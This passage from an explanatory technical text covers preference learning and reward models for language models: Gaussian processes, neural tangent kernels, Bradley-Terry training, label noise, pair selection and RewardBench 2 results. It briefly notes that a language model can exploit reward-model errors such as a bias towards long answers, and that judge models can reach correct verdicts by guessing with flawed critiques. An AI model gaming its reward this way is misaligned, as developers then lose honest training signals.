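The previous section used a player's rating in one game mode to predict their skill in another, with a known correlation between the two. A *Gaussian process* extends this to any number of items and computes the correlations from their descriptions. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume that, before any comparisons, all the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a mean of zero. In their simplest version, each score has a variance of 1, and the correlation between two items is

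$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big).$$

It is 1 for identical descriptions and fades towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\kappa$ controls how fast it fades.

For the choices, Chu and Ghahramani use Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$, as in Thurstone's Case V. They then find the most probable scores by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{f_w-f_l}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right)+\frac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f ,$$

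where $f$ lists the scores of the compared items and $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between them. If all the correlations were zero, the second term would be the penalty on large ratings from earlier, with $\lambda=1$. A Gaussian process is therefore a set of penalised ratings in which similar items have correlated priors.

The expected score of a new item $c$ is

$$m(c)=\sum_i \beta_i\,k(c,x_i),$$

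where $\beta_i$ is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to item $i$'s score at the best fit. After a single win for A over B, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are equal and opposite, so

$$m(c)=\beta_A\,[\,k(c,A)-k(c,B)\,].$$

This has the same form as the update formula, except that solving the full fit determines the multiplier instead of a step size.

With $\kappa=2$ and $\tau=1$, C's correlation is 0.98 with A and 0.20 with B. The fit gives $\beta_A\approx0.375$, and the scores are 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and 0.29 for C. The standard deviation of each score starts at 1 and falls to about 0.93 for A and B and 0.94 for C. One comparison moves C's score almost as far as A's, but it leaves both very uncertain.

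A new item D = (5, 0) lies in the same direction as A but much further out. Under the Gaussian process, its correlations with A and B are practically zero, so its expected score is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, as before the comparison. Other items unlike those compared also get the default score and high uncertainty. The linear model with weights (0.5, −0.5) gives D a score of 2.5, five times A's, and predicts that D would beat A 88% of the time, though nothing in the data supports such a confident prediction.

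The uncertainty also affects the predictions. The chance that $r$ beats $s$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(r)-m(s)}{\sqrt{2\tau^2+v}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference between their scores. The less the model knows about the difference, the closer the prediction is to 50%.

The model depends heavily on $\kappa$, which controls how quickly similarity fades. If $\kappa$ is too small, all items count as similar, and if it is too large, the model behaves like a rating system. Chu and Ghahramani choose $\kappa$ and the noise level to make the observed comparisons most probable, averaged over all the scores the items could have. They also try a separate $\kappa$ for each feature, so the data determine which features matter for similarity.

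They tested both versions on five datasets that list a numerical value for each item, such as the price of a house. The item with the higher value won each comparison. On the Boston housing data, with 13 features and 700 training comparisons, using a separate $\kappa$ for each feature reduced the share of wrong predictions from 12.9% to 10.4%. On a set of chemical compounds with 27 features and only 100 comparisons, the same change raised the error from 14.4% to 16.6%, probably because 27 constants are too many to learn from so little data. These tests used random pairs of items, so some test items had probably appeared in training. The comparisons also never contradicted each other, which makes them easier to learn from than most human judgements.

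The main practical limit is the number of items, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items compared. Ten times as many items take about 1,000 times as long, while extra comparisons between the same items add very little time. Faster approximations exist. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who cannot perceive small differences and to people with several conflicting utilities.

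### The same formula for neural networks

A neural network computes the score $f(x)$ by passing the description through several layers, with a large number of adjustable parameters $\theta$. After someone prefers $a$ to $b$, one training step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta(1-p)\,[\nabla_\theta f(a)-\nabla_\theta f(b)],$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(a)$ lists how much $a$'s score would change per unit change in each parameter. For a small step, $c$'s score changes by about $\nabla_\theta f(c)\cdot\Delta\theta$. The update formula therefore still holds to first order, with

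$$k(c,a)=\nabla_\theta f(c)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(a).$$

Researchers call this the *neural tangent kernel*. Two items are similar in this sense if changing the same parameters raises both of their scores. In a linear model, the gradient is the description $x$, so the kernel is the dot product of the embeddings and the formula is exact. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for language models and shows that its error is of order $\eta^2$, so the error shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller.

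Many networks compute an embedding $h(x)$ and then take a weighted sum $u\cdot h(x)$ as the score. The similarity then has two parts:

$$k(c,a)=h(c)\cdot h(a)+\nabla_\phi f(c)\cdot\nabla_\phi f(a),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters that produce the embedding. If those parameters are frozen, only the first part remains and the network behaves like a linear model. Training the whole network adds the second part, which also changes the embeddings themselves. If the weights $u$ start at zero, the second part is zero on the first step, because changing the embeddings cannot affect the scores yet.

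The similarity can change during training because the gradients depend on the parameters. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that it stays almost constant only in very wide networks with a suitable starting point and very small steps. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that a constant similarity cannot explain why deep learning works, because nothing the network learns internally would then affect how it generalises.

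Fine-tuning, or training an existing network further on a new task, seems closer to the constant case. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the table of similarities in a fine-tuned language model changed in scale but kept almost the same pattern. In some cases, the cosine similarity between the earlier and later tables was above 0.99, where 1 means they differ only in scale. If this also holds for preference training, the network's earlier training largely determines which items influence each other.

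However, a cosine above 0.99 is weaker evidence for preferences than it looks, because the update depends on the difference $k(c,a)-k(c,b)$. If all the answers are quite similar, most of the table is a shared component that cancels out of this difference, so the cosine could stay close to 1 while the differences changed considerably.

A neural network also doesn't return unfamiliar items to a default score. Its random starting parameters usually give different items different scores before any training. After training, the dot product of two items' gradients does not have to shrink as the items get farther apart. If the network is built from ReLU units, which are very common, its score eventually follows a straight line in any direction away from the data, so D could easily get an extreme score. A single network outputs only that score, with no standard deviation to indicate how uncertain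 it is.

One way to get the guarantee back is to fit a Gaussian process to a network's embeddings. But the model then measures distance between embeddings, so if an answer is unusual in a way that its embedding doesn't record, the model will treat it as familiar.

### Where the similarity comes from

People can write the features by hand. Fageot and colleagues give the example of describing YouTube videos by their channel, with one indicator per channel. Two videos have a similarity of 1 if they share a channel and 0 otherwise, so a win for one video raises the scores of all videos on its channel by the same amount. This transfer is easy to predict and check. But if the channel is the only feature, the model can never learn that one video on a channel is better than another, or that people like short videos whatever the channel.

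It is also possible to specify similarities without any features. Fageot and colleagues add a penalty for each pair of similar items, equal to half the squared difference between their scores times a chosen strength $\ell$. Suppose A and C are linked in this way, and the usual penalty on large ratings has $\lambda=1$. If nobody has compared C, its best-fitting score is

$$s_C=\frac{\ell}{1+\ell}\,s_A .$$

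With $\ell=4$, C gets 80% of A's score, as in the linear example. This works well when people can judge how similar two items are but cannot say which features make them similar.

Writing features by hand is hard for text and images. The usual alternative is an embedding from a network already trained on another task, such as predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Sun and colleagues keep these embeddings fixed and train only a small network on top of them. This takes little compute, and it lets a model trained on a few thousand comparisons draw on a huge amount of other data. But the embeddings were trained for a different purpose. If they place answers close together because they share a topic, the model will give good and bad answers on that topic similar scores, unless the comparisons show which smaller differences matter.

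A long embedding can also require a lot of comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on fixed embeddings will eventually predict the correct probabilities if the true scores vary smoothly enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the embedding, and $s$ is larger for smoother scores. With $s=2$ and $d=10$, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. Text embeddings often contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, for which the bound is practically useless. Such networks can still work well if preferences depend on only a few directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

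Fine-tuning the whole network also lets the comparisons change the embedding. Two answers that began close together can move apart if people consistently prefer one kind to the other. Fine-tuning needs more data and computing power, and small design choices can affect which preferences transfer.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, demonstrate this with two kinds of *reward model*, a learned scoring function for language-model answers. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes a weighted sum of the network's internal embedding of the answer. An implicit one uses the probability that the language model would write the answer, and its score is

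$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant.

Their analysis shows that an explicit model's updates depend on the answers mainly through the embeddings, while an implicit model's updates depend more on the particular words. A win for one answer can therefore leave an implicit model's score for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In their experiments, explicit models were more accurate than implicit ones on test answers that had been paraphrased or translated into another language. On mathematics and computer code, the implicit models did about as well or better. In the running example, an explicit model is more likely to raise C's score after A wins, provided that C really is just a rewording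 of A.

### A small example: Neural Bradley-Terry Rating

Fujii (2023), in *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, tested a method on items left out of training, which Kirchner's experiment did not do. The method passes each item's description through the same small network and fits the resulting scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The network can score a new item because it uses the same parameters for every item.

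In the first test, the items were images of handwritten digits, and the image of the higher digit won. The network never received the numbers. On new images, its average score rose with every digit, from 0.06 for images of 0 to 21.85 for images of 9. On average, images of 2 scored 3.58 more than images of 1, which corresponds to a 97% chance of winning. A 2 always beats a 1, and Fujii attributes the remaining 3% to ambiguous handwriting. But the exact gaps probably mean little, as in Kirchner's noise-free run.

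Fujii then made the comparisons unfair by multiplying the left-hand number by 1.4 and adding 0.1 before choosing the winner. This imitates settings such as search results, where people favour whatever appears first. A second small network took the scores as input and could learn to correct for the advantage. With this network, the model predicted 93.7% of results correctly, but the scores came out backwards, averaging 35.7 for images of 0 and 0.1 for images of 9, and the second network had learned to reverse them. Adding a direct connection that carried the scores past the second network restored the right order and raised the accuracy to 94.6%. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee sensible scores if another network can transform the scores before the prediction is made.

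The most relevant test used 50,000 simulated battles between 800 Pokémon, the creatures in a series of video games. Each description had six numbers for abilities such as attack and speed, plus 18 indicators for types such as ice or steel. Fujii held out a quarter of the Pokémon and removed every battle that involved them, which should leave about 28,000 battles. The network's scores for the 200 held-out Pokémon correlated at 0.95 with Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to all the battles. A rating system with the same training data would have given all 200 the same default score.

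This is strong evidence that a learned function can score new items when their descriptions contain what decides the comparisons. But the case is favourable, because the simulation computed the battles from rules that left out some of the game's mechanics. By contrast, when people compare two essays, their judgements depend on much more than any short list of features.

Fujii did not report results for a linear model, so it is also unclear whether the task needed a neural network. Fujii used the trained network to score imaginary steel-type Pokémon with all six abilities set to the same value. The scores were 6.15, 6.99, 7.83 and 8.67 for values of 70, 80, 90 and 100. Each step adds exactly 0.84, as it would in a linear model. Among five types with all abilities at 100, the scores differed by at most 0.15, so these types barely affected overall strength. How the points were distributed among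 the abilities mattered much more. Two Pokémon outside the dataset both had a total of 570 points, but one scored 6.28 and the other, with almost twice the speed, scored 9.84. These scores give the faster one a predicted 97% chance of winning. A linear model can also represent that difference by giving speed a larger weight.

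## Training a reward model on human comparisons

Fujii's test described Pokémon with 24 numbers that largely determined who won. A language model's answers have no ready-made numerical description, so developers use a language model to convert each answer into numbers. People have compared almost none of the answers that the resulting reward model has to score.

### From two answers to one score

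Developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. For each prompt $x$, the model writes two answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A person reads both and chooses the better one.

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the same language model. In the standard design, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes, developers add a linear layer that turns the network's final embedding of the prompt and answer into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training then reduces the average of

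$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the other one. This is the usual log-loss with a computed score in place of a stored one. A gap between two answers' scores predicts a human choice in the same way that a gap between two Elo ratings predicts a game. Sun and colleagues trace this use of the Bradley-Terry model to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, which justified it with a rule from psychology: people choose each option with a probability proportional to its utility.

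The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N* sampling, where the language model writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the language model to write high-scoring answers in the first place. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual objective, which is the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The best possible solution is

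$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that A and B were the only possible answers and were equally likely, and that A scores 1 higher. With $\beta=1$, the trained model writes A 73% of the time, which is also how often the reward model predicts that people prefer it. With $\beta=0.5$ the figure is 88%, and with $\beta=0.1$ the model almost never writes B. A smaller $\beta$ also makes it easier for the language model to exploit mistakes in the scores, such as a bias towards long answers.

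### The zero of the scale

Adding a constant to every score leaves the log-loss unchanged, as before. But when people only compare answers to the same prompt, one can add a different constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, and the loss still doesn't change:

$$[r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The comparisons therefore contain no direct evidence about whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. Differences between scores on different prompts depend on how the network happens to generalise.

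In theory, the constant does no harm, because it doesn't change which of $N$ answers scores highest, and in the formula for $\pi^*$ it multiplies every answer's probability by the same $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which $Z(x)$ cancels. In practice, training takes small steps based on a few sampled answers, and a large constant makes those steps noisier. GRPO, a common training method, removes the constant. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation.

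The zero point of the reward scale matters to anyone who wants a cutoff, for example to withhold every answer that scores below it. Subtracting the average score of some fixed reference answers sets the zero point, but the cutoff is equally strict across prompts only if each prompt has its own reference answers.

### Why separate ratings give no training signal

Suppose developers collect one comparison for each of 20,000 prompts, so that 40,000 answers each appear once. If every answer starts at 1500 and $K=32$, Elo gives every winner a rating of 1516 and every loser 1484. An excellent answer that beat a good one therefore gets the same rating as a poor answer that beat a terrible one.

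Other ways of fitting the ratings don't help. Without a penalty, maximum likelihood pushes each winner infinitely far above its loser. With the penalty from earlier and $\lambda=1$, every winner is rated about 58 points above the average and every loser about 58 below. Each pair poses the same fitting problem, so any method that treats the items alike must give all winners one rating and all losers another.

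Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where the average model had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons. Reward modelling typically has $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, and the best methods they cite need on the order of $N\log^3N$. Just including each of the 40,000 answers at least once would take about 210,000 random comparisons, ten times as many as in the example.

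Even perfect ratings for those 40,000 answers would help little, because the language model writes new answers throughout training, and each would start at the same default score. If $r$ is the same for every answer, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives back the original model. Best-of-N sampling has to pick at random, and GRPO subtracts an average equal to every score, which leaves zero and gives the language model nothing to learn from.

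### When a learned score converges

A neural network trained on fixed embeddings can succeed where separate ratings fail. Under Sun and colleagues' convergence theorem from the previous section, the network's score gaps and predicted probabilities both approach their true values as comparisons accumulate.

Besides smooth scores, the proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true score depends only on the embedding. If the embedding leaves out something people care about, the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also requires that very uneven pairs are rare, that the network grows with the amount of data while most of its weights stay at zero, and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

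Uneven pairs are a problem because the error in a score gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability divided by $p(1-p)$. This multiplies the error by 4 for an even pair and by about 101 when one answer wins 99% of the time. The guarantee also averages over pairs like those in the training data, so training on same-prompt pairs leaves the constant $c(x)$ undetermined.

### Getting the order right

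Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model can choose the best of several answers without accurate probabilities, as long as it puts the answers in the right order. They call this property *order consistency*, and any function that rises with the true score has it.

Ranking answers correctly is enough for best-of-N sampling, but not for training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Suppose three equally likely answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10, which preserves their order. With $\beta=1$, the language model should write the best answer 67% of the time, but training on the learned scores would make it do so more than 99.9% of the time. The gaps between scores matter here for the same reason they matter for lotteries.

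Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all of the noisy labels must put most pairs in the right order, but the theorem requires labels with very few errors. In one version, the model must agree with 99.5% of the labels and judges must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair, yet the accuracy it guarantees is at most 70%. When judges make mistakes on 30% of pairs, no ordering can agree with more than 70% of new labels, so the theorem doesn't apply.

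A more useful, practical proposal is to train a classifier that looks at one answer at a time, rather than comparing two scores, and predicts from the answer's embedding whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log odds of winning become the answer's score. This amounts to predicting whether Elo would have rated the answer 1516 for a win or 1484 for a loss. Two values are too few to be useful as ratings, but they work as labels because the classifier gives a high score to an answer that resembles many winners, even if nobody has compared it.

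The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, which is a Borda count. Answers to the same prompt face the same kinds of opponents, so if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a perfect classifier ranks them in the order of their true scores. Because the classifier scores one answer at a time, developers can use any standard classifier, including ones built from decision trees.

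### Twelve thousand runs

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues combined six language models, two sets of prompts (one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness), three ways of choosing answers, six noise levels, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. That makes 12,960 combinations, and they report more than 12,000 runs.

Sun and colleagues simulated the comparisons instead of collecting them from people. An existing reward model supplied each answer's true score, and the probability that the simulated labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer rose along a logistic curve with the gap between the two scores. The reward models they trained were small neural networks with the Bradley-Terry loss, identical networks trained as classifiers, and classifiers made of decision trees. To test each model, they generated 500 new answers to each of more than 2,000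 held-out prompts, selected the answer the model rated highest for each prompt, and looked up its true score.

The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry networks. With 40,000 comparisons, raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% hurt the Bradley-Terry networks more, and they were ahead only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In another test with a fixed noise level, the classifiers did better at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

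This is surprising because the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a false noise model can't explain why the Bradley-Terry networks did worse. The reason is probably how the networks behave when trained on limited, noisy data. That could depend on their size and settings, which Sun and colleagues kept the same for every run instead of tuning them for each method. Their results are a good reason to try a classifier when labels are noisy, but weaker evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss is the wrong choice when training all of a large reward model, since these experiments kept the embeddings fixed.

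### Which pairs to label

For rating systems, near-even comparisons are the most informative. For learning a scoring function, this is no longer true. Suppose that the score is $w$ times a single feature, and that two answers differ by $\Delta x$ in that feature. One comparison then contributes

$$p(1-p)(\Delta x)^2$$

units of information about $w$. The first part is largest for an even pair, but the second part is larger when the answers differ more. The product peaks at a score gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 0.5 contributes only 13% as much. Two nearly identical answers teach the model very little about what people like.

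Sun and colleagues' experiments fit this calculation. For each prompt, they generated ten answers and labelled either the two in the middle of the true ranking or the best and the worst. Models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the chosen answers at all. Training on the best and worst worked much better, but finding them already requires a reward model. Randomly chosen pairs, which developers normally start with, had gaps almost as small as those of the middle pairs.

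Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others, so the gaps in quality tend to be larger, which makes the labels more accurate. Suppose the gap between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. The judge is then right about 67% of the time. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within one prompt, the variance of the gap doubles for pairs from different prompts, and the judge is right 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that labels for these pairs are, on average, at least as accurate as labels for same-prompt pairs if the scores for each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the judge's accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

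In the experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar, and it mostly disappeared for the best-and-worst pairs. Comparisons across prompts also link the prompts to each other, which removes the arbitrary constant $c(x)$.

But the judge in these experiments was a program that could score any answer. A person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good proof, and might care more about the question than the answer. The experiments don't show that people can do this consistently. It seems safer to use an early reward model to find answers to the same prompt whose scores clearly differ, though this could miss differences that the early model can't detect.

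Some comparisons do not need a human judge. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", developers can generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, then use a program to check which one obeys. Lambert reports that in these narrow areas, such pairs can work better than pairs judged on general quality. However, the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, so by Pukdee and colleagues' result, the model may learn whatever distinguishes those sources.

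### Repeated labels, ties and strength of preference

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between labelling more pairs and labelling the same pairs several times. If each label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. But taking the majority discards the difference between 3–0 and 2–1, which loses about a third of the information in the labels. Training on the three labels separately keeps it. Labelling three equally difficult pairs once each provides just as much information and covers more kinds of answers. One label per pair is therefore a sensible default for training, while repeated labels are more useful in the test set and in a small sample for measuring how much judges disagree.

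Labelling forms also differ in the answers they allow. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. He says almost everyone reduces these judgements to a winner and a loser before training.

Discarding ties loses information about which answers are equally good. A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as the Arena does. For a score gap $g$, the loss is

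$$-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g=0$, so ties pull the two scores together. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test whether reward models handle such cases correctly. Their 102 questions with several right answers include naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and keep the right answers closer to each other than to the wrong ones. The model with the best overall result in their tests scored 81% on these questions, while another model scored 91%, so a model can be good at picking winners and still have arbitrary preferences between equally good answers.

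One can also use the strength of a preference as a target probability. If "slightly better" means 60% and "much better" means 95%, the loss is lowest at reward gaps of 0.4 and 2.9. But someone has to choose the percentages, and, to repeat Whitfill and Slocum's objection, the percentages conflate how much better an answer is with how reliably people would choose it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead supplements each comparison with a label of good, normal or bad for each answer. These labels give information about absolute quality, which comparisons lack. Adding them raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. The gain is small, but the benchmarks measure accuracy at picking winners, and absolute labels should be more useful for setting a cutoff.

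### Removing or modelling bad labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is the largest recent effort to clean up comparisons. It collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People carefully checked part of the data, and language models guided by their judgements checked the rest. The eight reward models trained on the data have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks, which suggests that cleaner data can make up for a much smaller network.

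Cleaning human labels can be expensive even on a small scale. Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about \$500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the developer and the supplier agree on what they want.

Filtering also risks removing real disagreement. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer vanilla to chocolate, and a filter removes the other 40 labels as mistakes. Before filtering, the best-fitting reward gap between the flavors is 0.4. Afterwards, every remaining label favors vanilla, so the fitted gap can grow without limit. Developers should check some rejected labels by asking the same people again, because people usually repeat a real preference.

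Another option is to keep the bad labels and allow for them in the model. Chawla and colleagues' mixture does this by treating a share $\alpha$ of the choices as coin tosses. With $\alpha=0.2$, every label has a predicted probability of at least 10%, so a single wrong label adds at most 2.3 to the loss, however large the gap. The ordinary log-loss has no such limit, so one mistake on an obvious pair can have a large effect.

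### Scores with a spread

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each of several ratings. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher than the other's:

$$P(y_w\text{ over }y_l)=\sum_s p_w(s)\sum_{t<s}p_l(t).$$

For example, suppose there are three possible ratings. One answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from lowest to highest, and another has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first answer gets the higher rating with probability $0.3\times0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.55$, the second gets it with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.29. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the winner's probability, as before.

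The paper argues that the spread measures uncertainty, and that a distribution with two peaks can represent disagreement between judges. The first claim is reasonable, but two peaks are hard to interpret. Suppose all the judges agree that one answer is better than another, but random error makes them choose the worse one 30% of the time. The model can fit this perfectly by always giving the better answer the middle rating, and giving the worse answer the lowest rating with probability 0.7 and the highest with probability 0.3. The worse answer's distribution then has two peaks, even though the judges agree.

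Its best model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on the benchmark built from human preferences (68.3% against 63.9%). The two models were built on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using distributions.

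### Models that write a judgement first

A *generative reward model* writes a critique of the answers before it judges them. People can read the critique, and writing it gives the model more computation to find mistakes. Some of these models score each answer, but others only pick the better of two, so developers need something like a tournament to turn those choices into scores.

Developers often train these models by rewarding them when their verdict matches the human label. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can earn half of this reward by guessing. They compared the models' critiques with human-written ones and counted how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning,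 because the answer to an open question is hard to guess.

Their remedy is to add a reward when the critique makes the same main points as a human one. Another language model measures the similarity. By comparing critiques with human ones, GPT-5 mini correctly classified 86% of 49 hand-checked critiques as sound or flawed, compared with 49% when asked directly whether each critique was sound. With such a small sample, these percentages are uncertain by several points, but the difference is large. A critique can also be right without matching the human one, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have been sound.

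Two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, were more accurate on held-out pairs when trained with the extra reward than when trained on verdicts alone. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model on a small set of them to predict the extra reward. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all of the data.

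### How accurate reward models are

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had asked language models. Except for questions with several right answers, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models. The table shows selected results in percent, with an asterisk marking language models that act as judges.

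| Model | Safety | Staying on topic | Facts | Maths | Exact instructions | Several right answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B* | 91.3 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 88.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
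| Claude Opus 4* | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.3 | 96.2 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

The best reward models are very good at recognising unsafe or irrelevant answers. They are much worse at checking exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", even though a short program can do this perfectly. A score of 66% when choosing among four answers corresponds to an accuracy of between 66% and 89% on single pairs, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

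The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 11 points, most likely because of the new training data. But a model built on Qwen3 8B and trained on the new data scored only 78.4, so the choice of language model matters too. Malik and colleagues found the same when they trained their own reward models. They also found that more than one pass through the data can help, although one pass is usual.

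All the models in the table are from mid-2025 or earlier. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the best judges today are probably more accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test language-model judges, but leaves out the questions with several right answers.

A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, those with higher scores produced worse results when used for training. Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-N sampling, but the scores predict training results less reliably. A higher-ranked reward model can give much worse results if it is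 built on a different model family from the language model being trained.

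## Checking what transfer between similar items breaks

A reward model can pick the better answer in most pairs and still update badly when trained on new comparisons. Its scores share parameters, so training on one comparison can change many scores, some in the wrong direction. This can happen even in linear models with a few items.

### When winning lowers a score

A method is *monotone* if an extra win for *a* over *b* never lowers *a*'s score and never raises *b*'s. Fageot and colleagues show that a linear model can fail this test with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (2, 0). Suppose that all the weights start at zero, the step size is 1 and someone prefers *a*. The weights then change by

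$$0.5\,(x_a-x_b)=(-0.5,\,0),$$

so *a*'s score falls from 0 to −0.5 and *b*'s from 0 to −1. The gap between them has moved the right way, and the model now gives *a* a 62% chance of beating *b*. But a third item, *c* = (0, 1), which nobody has compared, still scores 0. It was level with *a* before *a* won, and now it is ahead.

This can be a reasonable conclusion. If the first feature counts factual errors, preferring one error to two suggests that errors are bad, and an answer with none may be better than both. But if the feature is the amount of sugar in a biscuit, the person may like a moderate amount. Fageot and colleagues worry mainly about trust. People who notice that an honest comparison lowered their favourite's score may want to withdraw that comparison, or start answering tactically.

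If a model has only two items, it is monotone exactly when they have the same embedding or when

$$x_a\cdot x_b\le\min\big(\lVert x_a\rVert^2,\lVert x_b\rVert^2\big).$$

In the counterexample, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. Answers A = (1, 0) and C = (0.9, 0.1) from the running example also fail, because the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.82. This is why a win for A over C raises both scores. Embeddings of equal length always pass.

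Embeddings of equal length are not enough when the model refits all the data. Suppose a model describes five videos by channel and topic, with one indicator for each channel and each topic. Videos 1, 2 and 3 share a channel, and videos 3, 4 and 5 share a topic. The other channels and topics each have one video. Every embedding contains two ones, so all five have the same length. People have compared video 2 with each of the others, and video 1 with video 5, four times per pair. Each of these pairs is tied 2–2, so all the scores are 0.

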